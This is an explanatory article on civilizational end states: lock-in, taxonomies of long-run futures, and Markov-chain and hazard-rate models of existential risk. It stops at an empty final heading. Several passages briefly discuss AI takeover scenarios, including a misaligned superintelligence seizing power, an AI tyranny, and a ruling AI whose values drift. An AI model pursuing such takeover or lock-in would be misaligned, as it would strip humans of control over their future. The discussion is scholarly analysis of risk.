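# End states that a technological civilization might never leave

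## What makes an end state absorbing

An end state is a condition that a civilization might enter and never leave. Philosophers, astrobiologists and futures researchers have proposed many. Humanity might die out, or fall back to a pre-industrial level and stay there. It might stop inventing, submit to a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, unite under a benevolent world authority, or divide the world among powers too strong to conquer one another. It might withdraw into virtual worlds, give way to machines, or spread through space without end. These states attract interest largely because they could last so long. The Earth should stay habitable for humans for around another billion years, according to figures collected in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. An end state that began next century and persisted would last for nearly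 all of that time.

Two conditions can look permanent for different reasons. An observer who checked on a dead civilization and a stable empire once every thousand years might find neither changed. The dead civilization stays dead without any effort, because nobody remains to revive it. The empire lasts because its officials keep putting down revolts, training their successors and filling the granaries, and it would fall if they stopped.

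### States, sets and trajectories

A *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, and a *trajectory* is the path that history takes from state to state. Greaves and MacAskill picture each possible state, specified in full detail, as a point in a space, and history as a line through it. "The empire rules" is a region of that space, which includes states with good or bad emperors, and with or without famine. They call a region persistent if the world, once inside it, is expected to stay there for an extremely long time. By this definition, human extinction and human survival are both persistent.

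A state is absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. The textbook definition in LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* requires that leaving be impossible, not merely unlikely. For a civilization, the obvious example is the death of the last human.

An *absorbing set* is a group of states that a process cannot leave, though it may keep moving among them. A civilization might industrialize, exhaust its soils or fight a ruinous war, sink back to farming, recover over some centuries and then repeat the cycle. If the cycle never ends, its stages form an absorbing set, even though no single stage lasts. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) contains simulated futures that roughly follow this pattern, with 200 runs of 1,000 years for each scenario. Civilization collapsed nearly ten times per run on average in the scenario named Big Brother and about four and a half times in Sword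 of Damocles, while two other scenarios had no collapses. A thousand simulated years cannot show that a cycle is permanent. It is permanent only if no collapse ever kills everyone and no recovery ever takes the civilization beyond the risk of another collapse.

A *transient* state is one that the process will eventually leave for good, with probability one. An economy that runs on coal and oil is a fair example, since the deposits are finite and refill far too slowly to replace what is burned.

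Most of the hard cases are *metastable*, meaning that they last very long but have some chance of ending in each period. *Metastable Distributions of Semi-Markov Processes* (2024) describes this pattern in physical systems as long stretches of random fluctuation near an apparent equilibrium, followed by a sudden move to a more stable one. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (2016) requires the typical time to exit to be much longer than the time the system takes to settle down inside the state. An empire that recovers from a disputed succession in ten years and lasts for ten thousand would qualify. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) explains that once a system has settled into a metastable state, its time of exit follows an exponential distribution, so an empire of this kind has the same chance of falling in the next year whether it has lasted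 nine hundred years or nine thousand.

Writers on civilization use the word "metastable" more loosely. In *A knowledge-based model of civilization under climate change* (2020), every scenario ends in either a steady state or complete disappearance, and a civilization counts as metastable if it is headed for disappearance but will take a very long time to get there. The paper leaves open the hope that something favourable might happen in the meantime.

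### How the verdict depends on description, subject and horizon

Whether a future is absorbing depends partly on how coarsely one describes the world. No state is absorbing if the description tracks every atom, since dust moves even on a lifeless planet. If the description is only "some people are alive", much of history, including its revolutions, counts as a single unchanging state. MacAskill gives the example of a pleasant, free and varied society that lasts for thousands of years. Nobody would call that society stuck, but under a coarse enough description it stays in one state the whole time. It is therefore sensible to choose the feature of interest first, such as who rules or whether anyone does, and then ask whether that feature can change.

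Whether an end state is absorbing also depends on whose fate one is following. If a plague killed every human but spared most other mammals, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, and Greaves and MacAskill call the chance of humanity evolving again minuscule, but intelligence might still return to Earth. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill 2025) puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilization at more than 50 per cent, given the hundreds of millions of years available. If none did, MacAskill thinks the odds are about even that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about one in four or less that the region would stay empty. They are one philosopher's guesses, and he cautions that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability, which would make it harder for another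 species to rebuild.

Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not, so they would count a future in which machines of that kind had replaced people as survival. In May 2026, replying to Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, MacAskill put below 1 per cent the chance that some event before 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. The chance that humans lose control of their future could still be much larger, because he expects an AI that displaced them to spread to the stars itself. A reader asked whether the figure allowed for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, against which existing life might have little defence. The question is fair because MacAskill's case relies partly on another species taking humanity's place, which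 would require a functioning biosphere.

Whether a state counts as permanent also depends on the time horizon. An empire with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in each century has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the next thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. It is nearly permanent on a historian's timescale but not on an astronomer's. The same problem arises in engineering. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) models a structure that can reach collapse from every working condition and cannot come back, so given unlimited time it is certain to collapse. Because this is true of both good and bad designs, engineers have to study what happens before the collapse.

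Physical limits may eventually end any state a civilization settles into. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Sun will burn steadily for over 5 billion more years and that the era of stars will end in about ten trillion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that humans do) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. In the full text, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they list what could still end even a dominant institution of this kind: meeting more powerful aliens, running out of usable resources, or some disruption of the universe as a whole.

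So "permanent" has to mean something like "lasting until outside conditions end it", or else it applies only to the universe's final darkness. But it should not mean merely "very long". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that how long a collapse lasts is separate from whether people can recover from it, and that recovery may still be possible even when a collapse lasts a very long time.

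### Cannot leave and will not leave

The empire raises a difficulty that the dead civilization does not. Its rulers could dissolve it if they chose. Does that make it escapable?

The usual word for this permanence is *lock-in*, which on the plainest reading means that there is no way out. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* describes a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord wrote of key aspects of the future becoming "almost impossible to change". MacAskill objects that this reading leaves out some of the central cases. People with power may keep shaping a society the same way indefinitely, never changing their minds even though nothing prevents them from doing so.

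The natural fix is to drop ability from the definition and call a society locked in when its state is very likely to persist. MacAskill finds problems with this definition too. The pleasant free society counts as locked in if "the same state" is defined broadly, while the boom-and-bust cycle fails to count, though it should, if the term is defined strictly. Some turning points also matter without locking anything in. In his example, either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after superintelligence arrives. The winner's form of government might keep changing a great deal, but which country won could still affect the very long-run future.

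He prefers the definition by Finnveden and colleagues, which is based on uncertainty rather than on exits. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterward. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilizations run their course, but who still cannot predict the weather or the genes of people not yet born. Under this definition, extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the departure of many independent groups to colonize space in different directions, if that makes it impossible ever to coordinate them again.

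Suppose a dictator rules the whole world, will not die, and could call free elections tomorrow but never will. (Human rulers do die, so the case needs either a cure for ageing or a *digital mind*, a mind that runs as software and can therefore be duplicated, whether it was copied from a human brain or designed.) If lock-in means that nobody can leave, this world is not locked in, because the dictator can. One could reply that the other billions cannot, but then the answer depends on whose options count. That is why Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's wording. They point to beings whose makers gave them a dislike of certain changes. It is unclear whether an official with a built-in horror of elections is unable to hold one or only unwilling.

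Their own definition resolves the puzzle. Many political futures were plausible before the takeover, but afterward a well-informed observer expects only one, even though the dictator could still step down. If a dictator with the same powers and the same freedom to leave were undecided, and might well step down after some years of thought, the observer would no longer be confident of the outcome, and the form of government would not yet be locked in. MacAskill would add that even then the takeover mattered enormously, because dictators tend to entrench themselves and seldom have to face an opposing argument.

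The three people who proposed this definition concede that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but probably won't. MacAskill notes that "notable" and "significantly" have no sharp boundaries, and concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. Lock-in, so defined, happens at a particular time and removes uncertainty, whereas being absorbing is a property of a state. So although the stars burning out is as absorbing as anything could be, no event locks it in if the informed observer never doubted it.

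MacAskill has since moved back towards defining lock-in in terms of states. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026), which he wrote with Guive Assadi, uses "lock-in" for a civilization's entry into a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or into that state's basin of attraction. The basin is the surrounding region from which a civilization drifts into the state, so a society could be locked in well before it reaches the state itself. This definition also covers the dictator who will never resign, and it no longer requires prior uncertainty.

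*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and describes a case that fits neither "cannot" nor "will not". It models people and AI systems that revise their opinions partly by trusting one another. They are free to change their minds and not opposed to doing so. Below a certain level of mutual trust, the group's belief converged on the truth, but just above that level, all 15 simulated runs settled on a false belief.

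### What to ask of each candidate

For any proposed end state, we need to know what leads into it, what could lead out of it, and how the chance of leaving changes over time. People tend to neglect the last of these, though it can determine whether a civilization ever leaves. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure itself for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government is never guaranteed to last forever, but its risk of falling keeps shrinking, so it may never fall.

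*Technological maturity*, the condition in which a civilization has acquired nearly every important capability that physics allows, would also lower the chance of the state ending, because no new invention could then upset the established order. But that chance can rise as well. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society that halted its technology to protect its values might remain stable for millions of years and still be on Earth when the swelling Sun makes the planet unlivable.

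## The main classifications of long-run futures

People have classified humanity's possible futures for different purposes, so the same future can fall into quite different categories on different lists. Some wanted to know what could ruin the future, others where technology was leading, and one team wanted examples to help plan searches for alien technology. Few were trying to find out which futures are permanent.

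### Ways to fail

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He divided such outcomes into four kinds. In a *bang*, an accident or a deliberate act wipes out intelligent life fairly suddenly. In a *crunch*, human life continues but never develops into *posthumanity*, his term for a society of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours. In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realizes only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

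These categories depend partly on how far technology advances and partly on how good the result is. As Bostrom acknowledges, we can't tell which futures are shrieks until we know what is desirable. If a desirable future has to include most of the people alive now, even a smooth transition to a splendid posthuman world eighty years from now would be a shriek, because without a breakthrough in extending life, nearly all of them would have died before it arrived.

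Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, proposed four new classes, built around technological maturity:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization may collapse for good, stop advancing, or keep collapsing and recovering.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
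- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens.

All four outcomes waste most of what humanity could have achieved. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement about what is good. Like Greaves and MacAskill, he uses "humanity" in a sense that can include machines that replaced people. But if those machines had no conscious experience, he would call even a rich and capable civilization a flawed realization, because arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it.

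Toby Ord's *The Precipice* has a simpler list: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord also divides dystopias by who wants them. A small group may force one on everyone else. People may be stuck in one that nobody wants, because they cannot coordinate to change it. Or most people may want one, even though it falls far short of what they could have had. This division is useful for studying permanence because it identifies who or what keeps people from leaving.

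### Levels and directions

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) takes a more neutral approach and sketches a graph of technological development over time. The line can fall to nothing (extinction), swing up and down within a band (recurrent collapse), level off (plateau), or rise beyond the human range (posthumanity). He avoids the word "progress" because more technology need not make things better. He counts a society as posthuman if it meets any one of several criteria, which include population size, life expectancy and control over sensory input. Such a society need not have altered human nature.

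In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) classify the whole paths a civilization might take into four types. On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is now. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical inventions put it on a fundamentally different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond its home planet. They think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially given long-term astronomical processes. The types can overlap, since a civilization might suffer a catastrophe, rebuild, invent thinking machines and then settle other planets.

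### Ten worlds a thousand years from now

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu built the ten scenarios behind the simulated collapses described earlier. They wanted examples of what a distant civilization's technology might look like through a telescope, and they were dissatisfied with the common assumption that such civilizations grow exponentially. So they listed the combinations of a few basic features and discarded those that seemed inconsistent.

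One classification combines three features of society with five features of technology. The economy either has scarcity or doesn't, political power belongs to one, few, all or none, and society is either hierarchical or not, which gives 16 combinations. The features of technology include how far it overlaps with the living world, how many centres it has in space and whether anyone planned it. These five features give 360 combinations, so the classification contains 5,760 possible worlds.

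Next, the researchers scored each pair of features from 0 to 3 for consistency. Rule by one person, for example, did not fit with a society without hierarchy. Three social combinations and eleven technological ones remained, giving 33 possible pairings. The researchers judged 16 of these culturally compatible, then reduced them to ten by merging similar technologies. Anthropic's language model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair of features, but the researchers made the final judgements themselves because some of its assessments were wrong. They then worked out how people in each world would meet needs such as food and protection, and what technology this would require.

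Of the resulting worlds, Golden Age, Transhumanism and Out of Eden are stable without growth. Living with the Land and Restoration collapsed and then stabilized. Ouroboros alternates between growth and collapse. The other four are still growing. Big Brother is Watching, Wild West and Sword of Damocles grow by 0.12 to 0.35 per cent a year, while Deus Ex Machina, in which sentient AI leaves Earth and builds across the solar system, grows by 0.98 per cent.

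"Growth" here means growth in energy use, which tracks population because the team assumed that each person uses 75 gigajoules a year. A world can be stable in this sense without being stagnant in Bostrom's sense. In the Transhumanism scenario, for example, the population has stopped growing, but people have made Mars habitable.

The method also excluded some futures in advance. The researchers assumed that humans had neither died out nor split into several species, and their consistency test removed every world in which nobody rules. The December 2025 instalment of *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* adds the assumption that humans have stayed within the solar system. The team makes no claim about which scenarios are likely, and accepts that others following the same steps might describe different worlds. The ten scenarios are therefore better evidence of how varied the future could be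 than of how likely each kind of future is.

### Lists about artificial intelligence

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible aftermaths of advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017). He compares them by whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists, whether humans exist, whether humans are in control, safe and happy, and whether anything is conscious. In "benevolent dictator", a machine openly runs society and most people approve. In "zookeeper", it keeps some humans much as we keep animals. In two of the twelve, humans prevent superintelligence. A surveillance state bans the research in "1984", and people return to a pre-technological way of life in "reversion".

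More recent lists use decision trees. In *Ranking the endgames of AI development* (2025), Sean Herrington sorts futures into twelve "endgames" using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a disaster sets technology back by at least a century, whether anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), and whether it takes over. He ranks the endgames largely by how happy the average person would be, from "ASI Eutopia" down to "Hyper risk", in which a machine deliberately maximizes human suffering.

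In *Possible Futures*, Fernando Borretti (2026) uses six questions to distinguish ten outcomes. Much depends on whether people solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to adopt the values or follow the intentions they want. One superintelligence that reliably obeys its operator leads to a "World State", a few such superintelligences lead to "Power Concentration", and many lead to "MAD World". A superintelligence that instead follows an impersonal system of values becomes "The Singleton". But *singleton* usually means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, so Borretti's World State would also be a singleton.

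### Where the lists overlap and what they miss

The table matches the lists to nine candidates for a permanent future: extinction, collapse, stagnation, a benevolent world authority, tyranny, a lasting order of many powers, turning inward, machine successors and expansion into space. Some of the matches are judgement calls.

| List | Basis of division | Entries and the candidates they cover | Candidates without a clear place |
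|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Technology, speed and value | Bangs: extinction. Crunches: collapse, stagnation, tyranny that blocks technology. Shrieks: high-technology tyranny, bad machine successors. Whimpers: destructive competition among many powers | Benevolent authority, turning inward, successful expansion |
| Bostrom, 2009 | Level of technology over time | Extinction. Recurrent collapse. Plateau: stagnation. Posthumanity: machine successors, expansion | Collapse without recovery; all candidates defined by who rules |
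| Bostrom, 2013 | Lost value, and whether technology matures | Extinction. Stagnation: collapse, plateau, tyranny that blocks technology. Flawed realization: other tyrannies, unconscious machine successors, warring powers | All good outcomes |
| Ord, 2020 | Lost potential, and what survives | Extinction. Collapse. Dystopia: tyranny, bad orders that nobody can change | All good outcomes |
| Baum and colleagues, 2019 | Direction of the path | Status quo: stagnation near today's level. Catastrophe: extinction, collapse. Technological transformation: machine successors. Astronomical: expansion | All candidates defined by who rules; turning inward |
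| Tegmark, 2017 | Who is in control, and how humans fare | Self-destruction: extinction. Reversion: stagnation. 1984, zookeeper: tyranny. Benevolent dictator: world authority. Libertarian utopia: many powers. Descendants: machine successors | Recurring collapse, turning inward, expansion |
| *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* | Economy, politics, society and technology | Ouroboros: recurring collapse. Living with the Land: lasting loss of technology. Big Brother: tyranny. Wild West: many powers. Deus Ex Machina: machine successors, expansion | Extinction, benevolent authority, turning inward |
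| Herrington, 2025 | Questions about AI, ranked by welfare | Everyone dies: extinction. Major catastrophe: collapse. AI tyranny: tyranny. AI takeover with positive externalities: benevolent authority. Decentralised ASI: many powers | Stagnation, turning inward, expansion |
| Borretti, 2026 | Questions about AI | Misuse Doom, Classic Doom: extinction. Singleton, World State: world authority, good or bad. MAD World, Power Concentration: many powers. Orion's Arm: machines that settle elsewhere | Collapse, stagnation, turning inward |

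Suppose a machine seized power, kept a few million people as subjects and forbade them to invent anything. In 2002 Bostrom classed a similar case, a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, as a shriek unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. Under his 2013 scheme, the case would be a flawed realization if the machine had reached technological maturity and permanent stagnation if it never did. Herrington would call it "AI Tyranny", or "S-Risk" if the subjects would rather be dead, though he concedes that the inhabitants of such a world might find it very hard to tell which they were in. The case has no obvious place in Borretti's tree, where a superintelligence with its own goals either destroys humanity or mostly leaves it alone.

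Thriving colonies, enslaved digital minds and a galaxy of unconscious machines would all count as posthuman in Bostrom's 2009 list. Tegmark can separate them because he considers happiness and consciousness.

The name of a category can also be misleading. Herrington's "Everyone dies" requires only that the population fall by more than 99.9 per cent within a century of an AI takeover. Up to about eight million people could survive that, which is more than the roughly five million alive 10,000 years ago by Bostrom's figures. Herrington expects that the survivors would also die in many of these worlds, but if they didn't, the outcome would be a collapse.

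None of the lists has a separate category for civilizations that turn inward. A society that retreated into virtual worlds might count as posthuman under Bostrom's 2009 definition, because of its control over sensory input, or as one of Ord's dystopias that most people want.

### Whether anyone can leave

Most of these lists classify futures by their value or level of technology, and few by whether a civilization could leave them. The lists of existential risks require every entry to be permanent. Bostrom defines flawed realizations as impossible to put right, and Ord defines his collapses and dystopias as unrecoverable. Permanence therefore can't be used to tell the entries apart, and the definitions leave open whether any actual tyranny or collapse would qualify. Bostrom relaxes the requirement once, conceding in a note that recurrent collapse is a very long series of cycles that ends in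 extinction, and so is not strictly never-ending.

Bostrom's 2009 paper makes the most extensive comparison of how long different futures might last. Extinction is permanent. Recurrent collapse and plateaus both become less likely over longer periods, but Bostrom considers plateaus slightly more likely to last, because a very stable political system could prevent change. A posthuman civilization could return to a human condition, though he suggests that the yearly chance of this would decline over time.

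*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* also considers how long its ten worlds could last. The researchers think nine could conceivably persist for geological ages, although they call the prospects of several uncertain. They expect the tenth, Big Brother, to collapse because they consider autocratic government unstable. That instability is a premise of the story they wrote for this world, and their consistency scores do not test it. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks ubiquitous surveillance and chemical control of people's brains might make a regime impossible to overthrow.

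A reader, AnthonyC, objected to Herrington's list on these grounds. He thought "Misaligned AI without Takeover", in which an AI has the wrong goals but does not seize power, was metastable at best. He considered "Major Catastrophe" an event, after which the world might recover into one of the other endgames or decline into a worse one. Herrington largely agreed, and said he meant states that would dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium, not ones that would last forever. Another reader asked what could move humanity from one ending to another, and Herrington thought that was a good next question.

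Borretti describes one way back to the start of his tree, which the world would take if an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence failed. He also doubts that a ruling superintelligence would keep the same values through millions or billions of years of growth and self-modification, and he mocks the expected reply that it would obviously be clever enough to stop its values from drifting.

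## Markov chains and hazard rates for civilizations

A *Markov chain* is the simplest mathematical tool for studying how a civilization moves from one condition to another. It lists the possible states and, for each one, the probabilities of staying there or moving to each of the others in the next period. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the process got there. A state is absorbing if the process can never leave it, and a chain is absorbing if the process can eventually reach such a state from any starting state.

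### A civilization with four states

Suppose a civilization can be in one of four conditions. In "present" it has industry and dangerous weapons, and in "collapse" it has lost its industry. The others are extinction and secure maturity, meaning technological maturity that cannot be reversed. The table gives illustrative chances of each move per century.

| From | To present | To collapse | To extinction | To secure maturity |
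|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Collapse | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0 |

The columns for present and collapse form a matrix Q of transitions among the transient states, and the columns for extinction and maturity form a matrix R of transitions into the absorbing states.

Squaring Q gives the chances of being in each transient state two centuries from now, and cubing it gives the chances after three. The sum I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …, where the identity matrix I accounts for the starting century, gives the expected number of centuries in each state. As with an ordinary geometric series, this sum simplifies to N = (I − Q)⁻¹. Here N has the rows (8, 2) and (7.5, 5). A civilization that starts in the present can expect to spend eight centuries there and two in collapse, so it reaches one of the two endings after ten centuries on average.

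Multiplying N by R gives a matrix, B, of the probabilities of each ending. From the present, the probability of extinction is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.36, and that of maturity is 8 × 0.08 = 0.64. A civilization that has already collapsed is only slightly worse off, with a 0.40 probability of extinction and 0.60 of maturity, because about 94 per cent of collapses in this example end in recovery.

The civilization may move between the present and collapse states several times, but not forever, because each century it has some chance of leaving both. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without matrices. He argues that an unending cycle of collapse and recovery would need a cause that ruins every advanced civilization, that none of them ever counteracts, and that never kills everyone.

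Now suppose that a mature civilization has a 0.001 chance per century of falling back to the present state. Extinction becomes the only absorbing state, so every civilization in the model eventually dies out. Let T be the average number of centuries until extinction, starting from the present. The civilization first spends an average of ten centuries reaching either extinction or maturity. With probability 0.64 it reaches maturity, stays there for an average of 1,000 centuries, and then falls back to the present state. So T = 10 + 0.64 × (1,000 + T), which gives about 1,806 centuries, or 180,600 years.

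Few civilizations would last close to this average. Thirty-six per cent die out without maturing, typically within a few tens of centuries, while those that mature last about 2,800 centuries on average. A mature civilization would look permanent to almost anyone living in it, like the empire with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in each century, but it is only metastable. Making the leak ten times smaller would raise the average time to extinction to about 17,800 centuries, but extinction would still be certain.

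### When small risks add up to certainty

A civilization with a constant, nonzero chance of leaving a state will always leave it eventually, but it might keep getting better at preventing failure. Whether the state can then last for ever depends on its *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the hazards in successive centuries are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…. Provided that no single hazard equals 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the continuous version, in which the chance of surviving for ever is e raised to the power of minus the total hazard.

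If a civilization's risk of extinction is 10 per cent this century and halves every century after that, the risks add up to 20 per cent, and the civilization has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per century, its chance of lasting even a hundred centuries would be about one in 38,000.

A civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of ending in each century falls toward zero fast enough. If the risk in century k is 0.1/k, for example, it starts at 10 per cent and then falls to 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent. The sum of these risks grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so the civilization is certain to end eventually. It still has a 24 per cent chance of surviving a million centuries, and about a 6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred trillion years, which is long enough to outlast the stars.

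Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the outcome depends on how fast dangerous technology raises the risk. Safety measures cut the risk in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while dangerous technology raises it in proportion to some power of that time. If the power is below 1, the total risk over all time is finite and survival is possible. If it is above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even with the same safety measures.

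Strictly speaking, no civilization that faces a constant natural risk can meet the condition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. They exclude such disasters from their model, so surviving forever in it means never destroying ourselves.

### Is this a time of perils?

Some people believe both that humanity is in great danger now and that it could have an immensely long future. These beliefs are consistent only if the danger will shrink. The *time of perils* hypothesis is that the risk of catastrophe is high for a limited period and then becomes very low. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who gave it the name, imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and suddenly gains the power to destroy itself. Some learn in time to set limits, and others perish.

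In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that the resulting risk is unsustainable. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk were one in six in every century, humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 80 million of lasting ten thousand. Ord therefore expects that within a few centuries humanity will either protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term potential. *What is existential security* quotes his description of the goal, a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". For humanity to have an even chance of surviving the billion years or so for which the Earth should stay habitable, the risk would have to average no more than about 7 in 100 million per century.

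If Ord is right about today's risk, the present is a transient state, because either the danger or humanity will end fairly soon. But we can't tell from this alone which is likely to end first.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that the danger will fall far enough or soon enough. He mainly disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. Suppose that each century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and that the risk of extinction stays at 20 per cent per century. The expected value of the future is then only 4v, or four centuries' worth, because humanity probably won't survive for long. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only 0.1v, since survivors would face the same danger in the next century.

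A time of perils changes the calculation, but only if it is short. If the 20 per cent risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. The same cut is worth 3v if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, and its value falls back to 0.1v if the period lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year, with a long and happy life to follow if they survive. The first should do everything possible to stay alive, while the second will almost certainly die regardless and might do better to enjoy the time left.

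People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so their reasoning might suggest that the risk will rise rather than fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser and so reduce the risk, but Thorstad complains that they say little about how this would happen or why the reduction would be so large. He considers whether nations might unite and act for humanity as a whole. At least two countries already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, and many contain at least 5 per cent. Uniting them would multiply the number of people each of these governments cares about by twenty at most, and he thinks that those who expect the risk to fall need a far larger change. Governments might also become more patient, but he suspects that voters would reject any government much more patient than themselves.

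Thorstad's argument about unity seems too hasty. A world government might reduce risk mainly by ending arms races between states, and that benefit depends little on how many citizens each government represents. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage its risks. This is a large omission, since such an entity might cut the hazard rate very sharply.

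### Getting rich enough to be safe

Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument from a 2020 draft by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk might therefore rise with economic growth at first and later fall. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed that pollution follows it.

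Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technologies such as engineered viruses. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety. In practice, every country benefits from a safer world whoever pays for it, so each would rather let others pay.

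In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, the risk comes from technology, A, which grows by a fixed percentage each year and sets the maximum that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction, x, of this maximum that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, perhaps by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where α measures how strongly technology raises the risk and β how strongly restraint lowers it. The model requires β to be greater than α, so a society can always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and putting all its gains into safety.

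The outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, so its sum is finite and civilization has some chance of never destroying itself. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. Like the risk of 0.1/k, this hazard has an infinite sum, so catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero, and catastrophe is again certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence from economics that γ is above 1, and use 1.5 in their simulation. They start with a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year today and let technology grow by 2 per cent a year. The risk then rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and civilization has about a 65 per cent chance of survival. With these settings, their formula implies that the risk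 eventually halves about every 170 years.

In this model, if the danger comes from technologies that already exist, a civilization that stops inventing keeps its hazard rate fixed above zero, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Returning to the technology of 1924 would only delay the danger if people then repeated the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century. But if the danger comes from inventing things, stopping completely is the safest course. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that as long as any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero.

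With the new model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer Thorstad's complaint about consumption, but not his doubt that societies will spend wisely. They accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their results. They also accept that if β were no greater than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, which would itself destroy civilization. The model gives a reason why risk might fall, but the case for long-term survival depends on an assumption about how well safety measures will work against technologies not yet invented.

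Some evidence suggests that wealth makes people more cautious. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But much of this money protects the people who spend it or their fellow citizens, so it is weaker evidence that countries will pay to protect the whole species.

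### More actors and more threats

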